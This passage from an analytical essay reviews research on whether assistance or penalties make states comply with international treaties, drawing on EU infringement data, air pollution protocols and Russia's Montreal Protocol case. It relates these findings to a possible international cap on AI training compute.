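Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, also counts withholding a promised benefit, such as a loan or technology transfer, as a penalty. He and other scholars who apply economic reasoning to politics do not distinguish between imposing a burden and withdrawing a benefit, because both make a breach less attractive. Benefit suspension is therefore an ordinary penalty in enforcement theory. Under this definition, the purpose of the benefit does not matter, so suspending free computing time is equivalent to suspending the training of inspectors if the government values them equally.

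Downs also explains why some treaties need a separate benefit that the parties can suspend. States that reduce air pollution cannot deny cleaner air to a member that cheats, so they may have to withhold a benefit, such as a trade concession, under another agreement. A training cap would create the same problem. A state that broke it would still enjoy whatever safety the other parties' restraint produced, but the others could cut off its subsidised computing power.

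### Shallow treaties without penalties, deeper ones with them

If penalties made no difference to how much states would agree to, deep treaties without penalties should be common. Downs and colleagues looked for such treaties among US arms agreements made since 1945. The treaties on Antarctica, outer space and the seabed have excellent compliance records, but when the superpowers signed them, neither had cost-effective plans for major weapons in those places. The ABM Treaty was shallow in 1972 because neither side had the technology or the budget for a large missile defence, and it became deeper only as the technology improved. SALT II, signed in 1979, reduced the number of launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

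The Montreal Protocol, which managerial theorists cite as a success for technical and financial help, may also have been shallow. Downs and colleagues quote James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the protocol formalized cuts in CFCs that polluters were already prepared to make. Most of the cuts came before the protocol was ratified. These early cuts don't show how deep the protocol became after 1990, when the parties adopted a complete phase-out.

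As trade treaties became steadily more demanding, their penalties became stronger. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade treaty until 1995, a state that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. The negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) removed many trade barriers and ended the veto. A ruling now took effect unless every member rejected it, and the WTO would automatically authorise retaliation against a state that neither stopped the offending practice nor provided compensation. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts in trade barriers without this protection against cheating. Similarly, European Union members gave the Court of Justice more power to punish breaches as they deepened their integration.

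### A correlation in environmental treaties

Downs reports a broader test in which he and two colleagues scored fifty multilateral environmental agreements for enforcement and depth. The agreements came from a United Nations register, and all were in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five referred vaguely to measures such as "appropriate action", and ten specified a sanction, a procedure for imposing one, a fine or enforcement through domestic law. Deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement provisions, with a correlation of 0.74, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The result was significant at the 0.01 level, so a correlation this strong would rarely appear by chance if depth and enforcement were unrelated.

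The correlation can be explained in more than one way because the researchers scored depth by the change each agreement had brought about, rather than the change it required. They compared the situation at signing with later published descriptions of the agreement's impact. Downs takes the result as evidence that governments attach penalties to deep agreements. But if penalties make states change their behaviour, agreements with penalties would also score as deeper on this measure, even if drafters had added the penalties at random. Either explanation would support enforcement theory, but the correlation would not support it if the governments most worried about a problem accepted penalties and would have changed their behaviour without them.

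Downs calls the measure crude. He also concedes that governments might demand penalties for deep treaties and be wrong about the penalties' value. The cleanest test would compare many otherwise identical deep treaties, some with penalties and some without. But if governments usually attach penalties to deep treaties, researchers will find few without them to compare.

### Warships, trade barriers and chosen incapacity

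Even if states sign few treaties that tempt them to cheat, those few should produce more than their share of breaches. Selection should therefore distort the record of breaches less than the record of treaties, so Downs and colleagues examine prominent breaches to see whether the causes that managerial theory proposes explain them.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the early 1920s limited the warships of the main naval powers. Downs and colleagues report that arms control scholars regard it as the most ambitious agreement of its kind and the one with the most compliance problems. The United States converted two battle cruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which each came to nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each 20 per cent larger than announced. The Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95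 per cent heavier than announced, but it is poor evidence of a breach because Japan laid it down in 1937, after the treaty had expired.

Unclear wording caused some of the trouble. The treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification", and the parties disputed what Japan had built on its Pacific islands. But this does not explain why navies understated the size of their ships. Lack of capacity does not explain it either, because a navy needs no foreign help to build a smaller ship. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected. Downs and colleagues conclude that more transparency would have helped only if someone had been ready to respond.

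GATT's members broke its rules more openly. The European Community subsidised its oilseed producers, the United States restricted sugar imports, Japan restricted beef and citrus imports, and Canada limited exports of unprocessed salmon and herring. All four had capable administrations and broke the rules to satisfy domestic industries. Downs and colleagues attribute far more of the later improvement to repeated rounds of negotiation than to the slow dispute panels, which partly supports the managerial theory. But they also point out that between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to GATT.

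If penalties work, governments' reluctance to create strong ones needs explaining, and Downs and colleagues point to domestic politics. Each leader expects that a recession or a new foreign competitor will one day make trade protection very valuable to some industry, which will reward the government for providing it. Leaders therefore agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to allow an occasional breach when it is politically useful. A government that expected to need an exception for a favoured AI company would have a similar reason to want weak penalties for breaking a training cap.

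Downs adds that even a genuine lack of capacity can be partly deliberate. Governments decide how much money and attention to give the officials who carry out a treaty, and those officials decide how hard to work at it. Politicians often find more capacity for oversight after a scandal. Negotiators can also leave a rule vague on purpose because they could not agree on a clear one, so offering to clarify it will reopen the disagreement. Downs warns that responding to a breach with help can make matters worse, because the violator and other states may conclude that failing to comply is not very serious. These are reasons to investigate a government's excuse before accepting it, but not to assume that most excuses are false, because Downs gives no figures for how often states choose their own incapacity.

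### The oil tanker rules

The rules on oil pollution from tankers matter to both schools because the same states tried two methods. Under the old limit on discharges at sea, ships released between three and thirty times the legal amount. From 1978 the parties required separate ballast tanks, and owners almost always installed them even though they took up cargo space. In *Regime design matters*, Mitchell (1994) attributes the difference in compliance to the design of the rules, because both rules covered the same countries over the same period and shipping companies had strong economic reasons to break either one.

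Managerial theorists can credit easier inspection, but Downs and colleagues reply that the new rule also carried a stronger penalty. A tanker without the required certificate could be barred from doing business or detained in port. They quote Mitchell's estimate that one day of detention cost an operator about $20,000 in lost business, far more than the typical fine. Captains may no longer have been able to choose whether to comply on each voyage, but owners still had to decide whether to pay for the tanks, and the risk of detention gave them a reason to do so.

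Inspection became easier and the penalty heavier at the same time, so we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed. Each also depended on the other. A port could hardly detain a ship for a discharge that nobody had seen, and an inspector who found a ship without the required tanks needed some way to make the owner install them. Detention had another advantage over most treaty penalties because it fell on the company that broke the rule and withheld access to a port without weakening the ship inspectors.

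### Managerial replies

Managerial theorists reply that states hardly ever use penalties. Downs answers that a successful threat seldom has to be carried out. If every state believed that it would be punished severely for cheating, none would cheat and no state would be punished. Similarly, governments may settle disputes privately because they would otherwise face a formal process. Downs's answer rebuts the objection but does not support enforcement theory, because penalties would also be rare if they were irrelevant to compliance.

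Another complaint is that sanctions fall mainly on weak states. Chayes and Chayes argue that only major powers can impose sanctions alone, which makes the legitimacy of those sanctions suspect. Downs does not really rebut this. He says that most enforcement theorists avoid the question of legitimacy because they see penalties outside the law as a fact of international life. The complaint is serious for an AI agreement, because the states that provide the benefits would probably have the least to lose from a suspension.

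Retaliation can also spread. A state that answers one breach with another may harm parties that have complied, and the violator may strike back. The danger increases when the parties cannot be sure a breach occurred, because they may punish an innocent state and provoke a real breach. Downs accepts this and suggests requiring more evidence before any penalty, but making the penalty heavier. He also notes that a penalty need not copy the breach. Members of a fishing treaty can fine a state that overfishes, or stop talks with it on another subject, instead of overfishing themselves.

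Treaties with strong penalties can still attract members, although some scholars argue that such penalties keep states from joining at all. Among the fifty environmental agreements, Downs and his colleagues identified seven that began with a small membership and strong enforcement. Their membership grew by an average of 308 per cent. They were also deeper than fourteen agreements that had begun with nearly all states, soft commitments and no penalties. Seven successful cases are too few to establish a rule, and a treaty that starts with few members has more room to grow. Adding members may also weaken a treaty's effect. According to the conference paper *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, GATT and the WTO had their greatest effect on trade when they had the fewest members, and the effect faded as more states joined.

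The hardest cases for enforcement theory are the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole category of missiles, and START, signed in 1991, cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent and their delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent. Neither had formal provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues raise the problem themselves and say there is "no easy answer". They are inclined to accept both as deep treaties that needed little enforcement, since they never claimed that no such treaties exist. But they also question how deep the treaties were. Depth is usually measured against the behaviour of a Soviet political system that later disappeared, and a changed government might have cut its arsenal anyway.

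This answer fits START better than the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing START, but it signed the INF Treaty four years earlier, while it was still a superpower. The answer also shows how much the theory depends on what states would have done without a treaty, which nobody can observe. If states comply with a deep treaty that has no penalties, a defender of the theory can argue that they would have made the same changes anyway. A defender can also point to informal penalties, because each superpower probably knew that the other would respond in kind to a serious breach. Researchers can test the theory only if they decide how to measure depth and what counts as a penalty before they look at compliance.

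### Ideas and prices

Downs and colleagues concede that states may cooperate mainly for reasons other than either school's methods. They write that new technology, changes in relative prices, domestic political change and new ideas have inspired more cooperation and compliance "than have all efforts at dispute resolution and enforcement combined". Downs gives the example of the American companies that made CFCs. Once they had developed acceptable substitutes, they had reason to lobby for an international agreement against CFCs.

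Downs and colleagues still prefer to study enforcement, because policymakers know how to threaten a penalty but have little idea how to change prices or beliefs on purpose. Such changes also don't always help. They report that the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons was showing signs of strain as the weapons became relatively cheaper. A training cap could face the same strain if large amounts of computing power became cheaper and easier to hide, and a penalty that once kept a state within the cap might no longer be enough.

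## What tests of the two theories have found

Managerial theory predicts that most breaches will occur among states with weak administrations, while enforcement theory predicts them where compliance is burdensome and among states that can bear the consequences of a breach. The European Union is a good place to test these predictions because it has a standing procedure against members that break its law and publishes a record of most stages.

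### The European Union's infringement procedure

The European Commission, the EU's executive, first sends a formal letter to a state it suspects of a breach. The Commission treats these letters as confidential, as Börzel, Hofmann and Panke explain in *Policy Matters But How?* (2011), so the published data begin with the next stage, the reasoned opinion. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can refer the case to the European Court of Justice, which issues a binding judgment. A state that ignores the judgment may face a second referral and a financial penalty.

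Börzel, Hofmann and Panke (2009), in *Opinions, Referrals, and Judgments*, counted the cases against the twelve oldest member states between 1978 and 1999:

| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Formal letter | The Commission raises a suspected breach in confidence | Not published |
| Reasoned opinion | The Commission formally states that it sees a breach | 5,285 |
| Referral | The Commission takes the state to the Court | 1,646 |
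| Judgment | The Court rules on the case | 808 |
| Second referral | The Commission returns to the Court because the state has not obeyed | 115 |

The Court ruled against the state in about 95 per cent of its judgments, but it imposed financial penalties in fewer than a dozen cases. Only about 2 per cent of the cases that reached a reasoned opinion were referred a second time.

These totals are consistent with both theories. A managerial theorist would say that discussion resolved most breaches, while an enforcement theorist would say that states conceded early because they expected to lose in court. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to examine which states breach and which refuse to concede.

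### Weak administrations and powerful states

Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, used more than 6,300 violations of European law to test the managerial and enforcement explanations, along with a third based on legitimacy, the idea that states obey rules and institutions they regard as rightful. States with inefficient bureaucracies broke the law more often, and so did states with more political power in the EU. The other measures of capacity, national wealth per head and the number of domestic bodies able to block a decision, had no effect.

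The 2009 working paper follows the cases after the first breach. Börzel and colleagues measured bureaucratic efficiency with an index of three features of the civil service: performance-based pay, a lack of permanent tenure and public advertising of vacancies. They measured a state's power by the size of its economy and its voting power in the Council of Ministers, where national governments vote on EU laws. Voting power is the proportion of possible votes in which a state could turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

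Enforcement theory makes two opposite predictions about powerful states. They may be less sensitive to penalties, so their breaches should last through more stages, or they may frighten the Commission into dropping cases, so the cases should end sooner. The data gave some support to the first prediction and none to the second. States with more voting power had more first and second referrals relative to the amount of law in force, while states with efficient bureaucracies had fewer first referrals and judgments. Efficient states also settled a larger share of their cases before the first referral.

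Denmark and the Netherlands, which combine efficient administrations with little voting power, did well at every stage. Italy, which has an inefficient administration and a lot of voting power, did badly throughout. Portugal began with a rather poor record but closed its cases in 1.1 years on average, compared with 2.1 years for Italy. Börzel (2012) also contrasts Portugal, which tends to settle early, with Italy and Belgium, which sometimes fail to comply even after the Court has convicted them twice.

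These findings support each theory at a different point in the procedure. Capacity helps explain which states break the law and which of them correct the breach once the Commission has pointed it out. Lack of capacity is a less convincing excuse after a judgment. Börzel and colleagues point out that few of a state's cases are before the Court at any one time, so even a weak administration should be able to move money and staff to them. A government that still does not comply has probably given the matter low priority or decided to resist. The early stages thus resolve many involuntary breaches, and the cases that remain are more likely to be deliberate.

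The evidence is weaker for the later stages than for the early ones. Efficiency had no significant effect on the share of cases that moved from referral to judgment or from judgment to second referral, but fewer cases reached these stages, which makes any effect harder to detect. The model of second referrals explained only 12 per cent of the variation between countries and years, against 43 per cent for first referrals. Neither voting power nor efficiency had a significant effect on how long cases lasted in the first analysis, but both did in a version that dropped the measures of legitimacy and allowed power and efficiency to affect each other.

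Belgium also fits poorly with the explanation based on power. It has little voting power, yet its relative record worsened at each stage, and one of its cases lasted 17.9 years. Börzel and colleagues blame its inefficient bureaucracy and the many domestic bodies that can block or delay a decision. If they are right, managerial theory still partly explains some breaches that last through two judgments.

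Legitimacy explained very little. States whose citizens expressed more respect for the rule of law did not settle their cases earlier. This counts somewhat against Chayes and Chayes's claim that norms lead states to comply, although the only available survey dated from 1992–93 and covered ordinary people, not officials.

Börzel and colleagues found in 2011 that the rate of breach varied even more between policy fields than between countries. In an average year, EU member states violated about 7 per cent of the laws on enterprise, but they usually settled those cases in less than two years. Fisheries produced few cases, but these took about three years. Complex directives led to more breaches, and directives that built on existing European law led to fewer. The finding on complexity fits managerial theory. The finding on existing law could fit either theory, because an unfamiliar rule is harder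 to apply and usually also demands more change.

Court proceedings seem to work on unwilling governments. Using data on nearly 40 years of infringements, Mbaye (2010) found support for explanations based on structural difficulties in the member states, but also found that officials could overcome a lack of political will when they faced judicial proceedings. This is close to what enforcement theory predicts, although a court case also clarifies the rule and draws a minister's attention to it.

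### Air pollution and the capable violator

Treaties on air pollution allow a more exact test because they set a numerical limit for each state. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 set national emission ceilings for four pollutants, which the parties had to meet by 2010. Every party met its ceiling for sulphur, but some exceeded others, especially the one for nitrogen oxides, which come mainly from burning fossil fuels. A 2018 study tested whether the three managerial causes of breach explained this record and found little support for any of them.

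The protocol's wording was clear, and the parties had not disagreed about what it meant. They also had enough time to act, and unexpected social and economic developments explained only a small part of the failures. The test measured capacity by national income per head and the World Bank's Government Effectiveness index, which draws on the views of experts, businesses and citizens about public services, the civil service and the quality of policy. More capable states did not comply better, and in some versions of the analysis they did significantly worse.

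*Does capacity increase compliance?* (2020) extended the test to five protocols on air pollution, with 176 national targets for 31 European states. It measured how far each state's emissions were above or below its target in the deadline year. It also accounted for how demanding each target was, which most earlier studies had not done. For example, Germany's NOx emissions were 83 per cent above its 2010 ceiling when the Gothenburg Protocol was adopted, and still 23.4 per cent above it in 2010.

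Capacity again had a negative effect on compliance. The Government Effectiveness index runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, and Finland scores roughly one point higher than Portugal. An extra point was associated with emissions about 11 percentage points higher as a share of the target. Higher income per head and higher scores on a separate measure of the quality of public administration were also associated with worse compliance. So were more demanding targets, as enforcement theorists would expect. But they would expect capacity to make no difference, so its negative effect does not fit their theory either.

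The study suggests that capacity helps a government achieve whatever it wants most, which may not be compliance. Its example is Norway, which missed its NOx target by a wide margin despite early and repeated warnings from Norwegian experts. A 1999 study estimated that meeting the target would cost only 200–300 million kroner a year. Officials proposed a NOx tax several times, but ministers did not adopt one. Meanwhile, other parts of the same administration helped the oil industry find and extract more petroleum. Harald Rensvik, the top official in the environment ministry from 1996 to 2011, said in an interview that the political forces behind the oil industry had tended to outweigh those behind environmental protection.

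Norway's breach was therefore deliberate. Yet *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?* (Kokkvoll Tveit, 2018) argues that enforcement theory cannot explain the case either. Norway imposed a NOx tax in 2007 even though the protocol had no strong penalty to force it to, but the tax came too late to meet the deadline. The timing suggests that the obligation had some influence, but less than the oil industry did.

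A state with plenty of money and skill can still breach a treaty if its ministries don't coordinate. The experts on environmental treaties who took part in *What Factors are Associated with Multilateral Environmental Agreement Noncompliance* overwhelmingly linked breaches to a failure to consult other parts of government early, particularly during negotiations. Foreign money would do little to help if, for example, the environment ministry had promised something that the energy ministry would not deliver. The government would need to settle that conflict at home.

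It is doubtful that these European results apply to poor states. Most of the states in the sample are in the middle or upper part of the world income range, although their incomes vary widely. Between 1985 and 1993, average income per head in Ukraine, the poorest party to one of the protocols, was 9.4 per cent of Luxembourg's. Capacity may matter a great deal until a government can measure its emissions and enforce a law, and very little after that. A sample with few states below that point could not reveal the difference. The tests also measured states' existing capacity, not what happened when a state received or lost compliance assistance. The results count against the claim that lack of capacity causes most breaches everywhere, but they do not show that a state with no inspectors could comply without help.

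Broader data on environmental treaties are mixed as well. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, describes a database in which experts rated compliance with about thirty environmental regimes on a five-point scale. Compliance was generally high, and it tended to rise after major changes in a regime even though many obligations had become deeper. The database's directors took this as evidence against Downs and colleagues. But compliance was lower in regimes that set different obligations for different states, which should have made compliance easier for weak states. Simmons warns that neither result proves a cause, because negotiators may have set different obligations in regimes where they already expected poor compliance. She also notes that outsiders cannot tell what information the experts based their ratings on.

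### Do treaties change states or screen them?

All these studies compare states that chose to join a treaty. A treaty may constrain its members by attaching harmful consequences to a breach, or it may screen them by attracting only states that were going to comply anyway. Simmons links screening to the difficulty of joining, since an obstacle such as a hard fight over ratification discourages governments that do not mean to comply. Simmons links constraint to the consequences of a breach, such as retaliation or a lost reputation, which can change the behaviour of a government that would otherwise have cheated.

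The best-known dispute about this concerned Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreement. A member that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports, without the IMF's approval. Members can delay accepting it, so researchers can compare those that have accepted with those that have not. In 2000 Simmons argued that acceptance made governments less likely to impose restrictions. In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein replied that governments accepted the article when they could already comply with it. When she used a statistical model that accounted for this choice, little of the effect remained.

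Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered by matching states that had accepted the article with similar states that had not, and still found that acceptance made a difference. But matching can account only for differences that researchers have measured. Two governments may have similar economic statistics even though only one intends to keep its payments free. Von Stein's model was designed to account for such hidden differences, but it relied on assumptions about how they influence both acceptance and compliance. In her later review, Simmons calls the available methods "highly imperfect" and says that each involves trade-offs.

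Whether treaties constrain their members or mainly screen out states unlikely to comply is still an open question for other subjects. *Screening or constraining?* (Kokkvoll Tveit, Hovi and Stiansen, 2023) examined it for the air pollution treaties. The question matters for any agreement that rewards its members, because rewards weaken screening. A state that joined an AI agreement mainly for the free computing time might have little interest in the cap itself.

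There is some evidence that a legal commitment can lead a state to keep its word under pressure. Between 2002 and 2006 the United States asked other countries to promise not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and threatened some of them with the loss of military aid. Members of the court could not make that promise without breaking their duty to cooperate with it. According to Simmons, Judith Kelley found that members with a strong commitment to the rule of law were especially likely to refuse. In three of her four case studies (Australia, Costa Rica and Estonia), the government cited its earlier legal obligation as the main reason for refusing. The fourth country, Botswana, gave in. The refusals support the managerial claim that norms matter, and they show that a threat to withdraw a benefit can fail when giving in would mean breaking a rule the state values.

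### Inferring intent from a record of breaches

None of the statistical studies described here directly measures governments' intentions. Researchers infer intent from traits such as the efficiency of the bureaucracy or the size of the economy, and the inference can be wrong in either direction. A state with a weak administration may also want to cheat. Börzel and colleagues note that their efficiency index is closely correlated with measures of corruption, so part of what looks like inability may be officials protecting someone's interests. Their measure of power, a state's votes in the Council, is just as indirect, because those votes have no formal bearing on how the Court decides a case.

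*Does capacity increase compliance?* relies mainly on intention for its explanation but has no measure of it for the 31 states. Obvious substitutes, such as stable democracy and high development, would have been misleading, because they might suggest that Norway strongly wished to comply. Researchers learned about Norway's priorities from official warnings, cost estimates and interviews with former members of the government. The other parties to a treaty can rarely gather that much evidence about one breach, especially while it is still going on.

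The record of breaches is also incomplete. Börzel (2001) states that no data measure the actual level of non-compliance in the EU. The number of cases depends on how states behave, but also on how actively the Commission looks for breaches and how many laws are in force. Börzel's later book, *Why Noncompliance*, reports that non-compliance has declined since the 1990s even though the EU has added members and laws. Any fall in the number of cases may be partly due to the Commission having fewer resources or leaving more enforcement to private lawsuits in national courts.

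Some of the missing cases would favour managerial theory and others enforcement theory. Cases that end with a confidential formal letter never enter the published data, and they probably include many honest mistakes that a state corrected as soon as someone pointed them out. Breaches that a government has deliberately hidden may never even lead to a letter. Nobody knows which group is larger, so the Commission's figures cannot show the true proportion of deliberate breaches.

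The tests are also limited by the subjects of the treaties they cover. The data in Börzel's book concern the rules of the internal market, where compliance is mostly good. In a review of the book, the political scientist Daniel Finke points to more serious failures elsewhere: most members did not comply with the EU's scheme for resettling migrants, and members of the euro area broke the common rules on budgets. Governments and voters cared more about migration and budgets than about product standards.

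Few of the tests concern security, and those that come closest give less reason to be confident that help alone would produce compliance. Simmons reports a study by Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun, who found that about 34 per cent of alliance treaties over two centuries ended in opportunistic violation. Violation was more than twice as likely after a significant change in a member's power or political institutions, or after the formation of a new outside alliance. James Morrow's study of the laws of war, which included the rules on chemical and biological weapons, found that ratification alone did not improve compliance. States were more likely to violate the rules when the enemy had clearly done so first, and when both sides had ratified the treaty. A shortage of trained staff does not seem to explain either pattern. But members of an alliance promise each other support, and the laws of war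 restrain armies already fighting, whereas a cap on training compute would require states to give up a technology in peacetime while their rivals might be secretly developing it.

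## How existing regimes combine assistance with suspension

Governments that run treaties often use both the help favored by managerial theory and the penalties favored by enforcement theory. Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, argues that the two work better together than either does alone. His main evidence comes from the European Union, which he compares with treaties on trade, the environment and human rights. He traces how a breach is handled from the first warning to the last penalty.

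### Tallberg's ladder

Tallberg calls the EU's system a "management-enforcement ladder". It is an example of a response ladder, a fixed order of responses to a breach that starts with inquiry and help and ends with penalties. It has four rungs:

1. Help and clear rules, to prevent breaches that come from incapacity or misunderstanding.
2. Monitoring, to expose the breaches that still occur.
3. Legal proceedings, which put pressure on the state and also settle what the rule means.
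4. Penalties, for a state that refuses to accept the court's ruling.

The EU starts helping members before any breach. Its LIFE fund supports environmental protection, and two larger funds support regions that suffer when markets open. New members can negotiate extra time to adjust, as Spain and Portugal did for the internal market. From 1993 to 1999, the Karolus programme paid for exchanges of national officials who applied the market rules. The Commission also issues guidance where an unclear rule has led to needless breaches.

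The Commission monitors compliance mainly through complaints from citizens, companies and other groups. Complaints cost less than its own inquiries and bring in facts it could not otherwise get. It then talks informally with the government concerned, which resolves many cases that arose from a misunderstanding. Of the 1,900 cases the Commission closed in 1999, 763 ended before it sent a formal letter.

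The formal procedure of letters, reasoned opinions and court cases comes next. The letters are confidential, but the Commission's annual reports count them. From 1978 to 2000 the Commission sent 15,577 letters to the twelve oldest members and referred 1,737 cases to the Court, about 11 per cent of the number of letters. While a case is open, the Commission names the state in press releases and on published scoreboards. Private parties can add pressure by suing their own government in a national court for breaking European law, and since the Court's *Francovich* ruling they can claim compensation for their losses.

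The last step dates from 1993, when the Treaty on European Union allowed the Court to fine a state that ignored its judgment. The Commission first used this procedure in January 1997, and by the end of 2000 it had proposed daily fines in 21 cases, ranging from 6,000 to 264,000 euros. Its guidelines call for a higher fine where a state might repeat the breach, to cancel any economic advantage. This is close to the standard that Downs and colleagues proposed. The Court had to impose a fine in only one of these cases, over waste dumping in Crete.

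### What the fines added

The best evidence for escalating measures comes from the years before fines were added as the final step. The Court could already interpret the rules, but if a state ignored a judgment, the Commission could only start new proceedings. The number of ignored judgments kept growing, and many were years old. Governments began to clear the backlog once fines became possible. One of the cases they settled was a dispute with France in which the complaint was fifteen years old and the judgment eleven years old.

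This comparison is better than most because the members and the Court stayed largely the same while the penalty changed. But in the 1990s the Commission also began handling cases faster, encouraging more complaints, publishing more about violators and meeting regularly with governments to negotiate settlements. Some of the improvement may have come from these reforms. The fines more likely explain compliance with the old judgments, since those governments had already resisted years of argument.

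Tallberg also finds that some breaches in the EU come from lack of capacity and others from choice. He counts a breach as a capacity problem only if the central government could not have secured compliance by itself. If it gave in to an interest group, he treats the breach as a choice. Finland had a capacity problem after it joined in 1995, because the semi-autonomous Åland Islands had their own legislative powers and delayed the adoption of European directives. Proceedings against Finland fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999, after it reached an arrangement with the islands. Spain chose not to implement directives on air pollution because upgrading its own system would have cost too much. A fine could change Spain's calculation, but at most it could make Finland look harder for an arrangement, since the government would still lack the power to legislate for Åland.

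The penalty in this ladder is a fine, which leaves the preventive help in place. A state that pays 20,000 euros a day can still send its officials on exchanges and apply for environmental grants. The EU's experience therefore supports combining help with penalties, but it offers little evidence about withdrawing help as a penalty.

Tallberg contrasts the EU with the WTO, whose penalties only compensate the injured state. The EU lost a dispute over its ban on hormone-treated beef. It accepted the ruling and the complainants' right to retaliate in proportion, but kept the ban. By April 2000, governments had refused to comply with four of the WTO's 32 final decisions. A rich member can choose to accept this kind of penalty instead of complying.

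The two organisations also differ in who brings cases. EU members hardly ever take each other to court, because they fear retaliation and diplomatic trouble. The Commission has no such worry, and it opened an average of more than 800 cases a year over two decades. WTO members, who have to bring cases themselves, opened about thirty a year. Tallberg doubts that many governments would give an independent body so much power elsewhere.

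Under most treaties, the members have to decide for themselves when to help and when to punish. Tallberg quotes Kal Raustiala and David Victor, who drew on studies of eight areas of environmental regulation and found that penalties had worked when governments used them, "especially when the sanction has been to withdraw assistance". Tallberg cites the ozone treaty as a leading example of assistance and penalties working together, and Russia as a country that complied only after a threat of penalties.

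### The Montreal Protocol's list

Under the Montreal Protocol, a party that doubts another's compliance can report its concerns to the secretariat. The secretariat can also raise a case, and a party can report itself if it has tried in good faith and still cannot comply. A committee of ten parties examines the case and looks for a friendly settlement. It then makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties, which decides what to do. Sand (1996), in *Institution-Building to Assist Compliance with International Environmental Law*, notes that negotiators later copied the procedure in two protocols on air pollution.

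In 1992 the parties agreed on a list of measures they might take against a breach. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) hosts the treaty's secretariat, and the list appears in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*:

- **Item A:** assistance, including money, training, technology and help with collecting and reporting data.
- **Item B:** cautions.
- **Item C:** suspension of specific rights and privileges under the protocol, with or without a time limit.

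The rights that item C allows the parties to suspend include those on trade, production, technology transfer and funding. The list therefore allows the parties either to give funding and technology to a state in breach or to take them away. It has no rule for choosing between the two, and it does not specify whether the parties must try assistance and cautions before they suspend anything. Russia soon raised the issue of whether they must.

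### Russia announces a breach

The Soviet Union joined the Montreal Protocol in 1988 with the duties of an industrialised state. When it broke up, Russia inherited those duties and most of the factories. In 1990 Russia had produced 110,000 of the Soviet Union's 125,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances. Werksman (1996) explains in *Compliance and Transition* that Russia kept within its limits until 1995, but admitted that it did so only because its industry had collapsed. It had not converted its factories, and it was due to stop producing and consuming CFCs and several other substances by 1 January 1996.

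Russia raised the possibility of a breach in October 1994 and confirmed in May 1995 that it could not meet the deadline. It asked for up to five more years, money and technical help, and no new restrictions on its exports. It also argued that the collapse of the Soviet Union was *force majeure*, an event beyond a state's control that excuses it from a duty. Werksman concludes that Russia made this argument to win sympathy and had no intention of leaving the treaty.

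Most of this fits managerial theory. Russia declared the problem in advance, said that it accepted the treaty's aims and blamed a shortage of money. But its incentives were an obstacle as well as its capacity. The treaty's expert panel noted that Russia would probably still find it in its interest to make and use the old chemicals, because it had no factories for the substitutes. In late 1995 the UNEP Ozone Secretariat also pointed out that Russia had reported its production but had given no precise figures for consumption, recycling or exports. The exports mattered because many former Soviet republics had not joined the protocol, and selling to them was itself a breach.

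### Conditional money and restricted exports

The parties decided on a response in Vienna in December 1995, before the deadline had passed. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, they recommended international help for Russia but made payment depend on Russia settling with the committee any questions about its reports and conduct. They also let Russia keep exporting the controlled substances to industrialised parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Russia had to ensure that nobody resold the substances to other parties.

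Russia objected strongly. It read the 1992 list as a sequence the parties had to follow, from assistance to cautions to suspension, and complained that they had gone straight to the harshest measure. It demanded a vote. The secretariat replied that when only one party objected, the practice was to record the objection and adopt the decision by consensus. Werksman calls this "consensus minus one" and thinks it may matter more for the treaty's future than the decision itself. If Russia could have blocked the measure, the parties could have used item C only against states that agreed to it.

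The trade measure was vaguer than Russia's reaction suggests. The parties allowed one kind of export, left a ban on sales to other industrialised parties implicit, and did not mention Russia's own sales to developing countries. Werksman doubts whether they had imposed any ban. Russia nevertheless behaved as if they had. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/31* records that from July 1996 Russia exported only to developing-country parties and to parties in the Commonwealth.

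The money came with firmer conditions. Russia could not use the protocol's own fund, which was for developing countries and to which it owed more than $54 million in unpaid contributions. It turned instead to the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects. The GEF's council divided the Russian projects into three instalments and attached conditions to each. The first instalment was an $8.6 million grant for replacing CFC propellants, to which the Russian enterprise had to add $5.6 million. It was meant to remove 10.5 per cent of Russia's 1992 consumption. The council approved the second instalment on condition that the ozone secretariat confirmed it had received satisfactory answers to the committee's questions.

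Russia could meet this condition without funding, because it only had to count its exports and answer letters. It needed funding to convert its factories, so if the GEF had refused to pay until Russia stopped making CFCs, it would have withheld the money Russia needed to stop.

### The end of CFC production

In *Decision VIII/25* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, 1996), the parties to the Montreal Protocol formally found Russia in breach. They noted considerable progress but kept the funding conditional. A year later they expected another breach but still recommended that the Global Environment Facility (GEF) look favourably on Russian projects.

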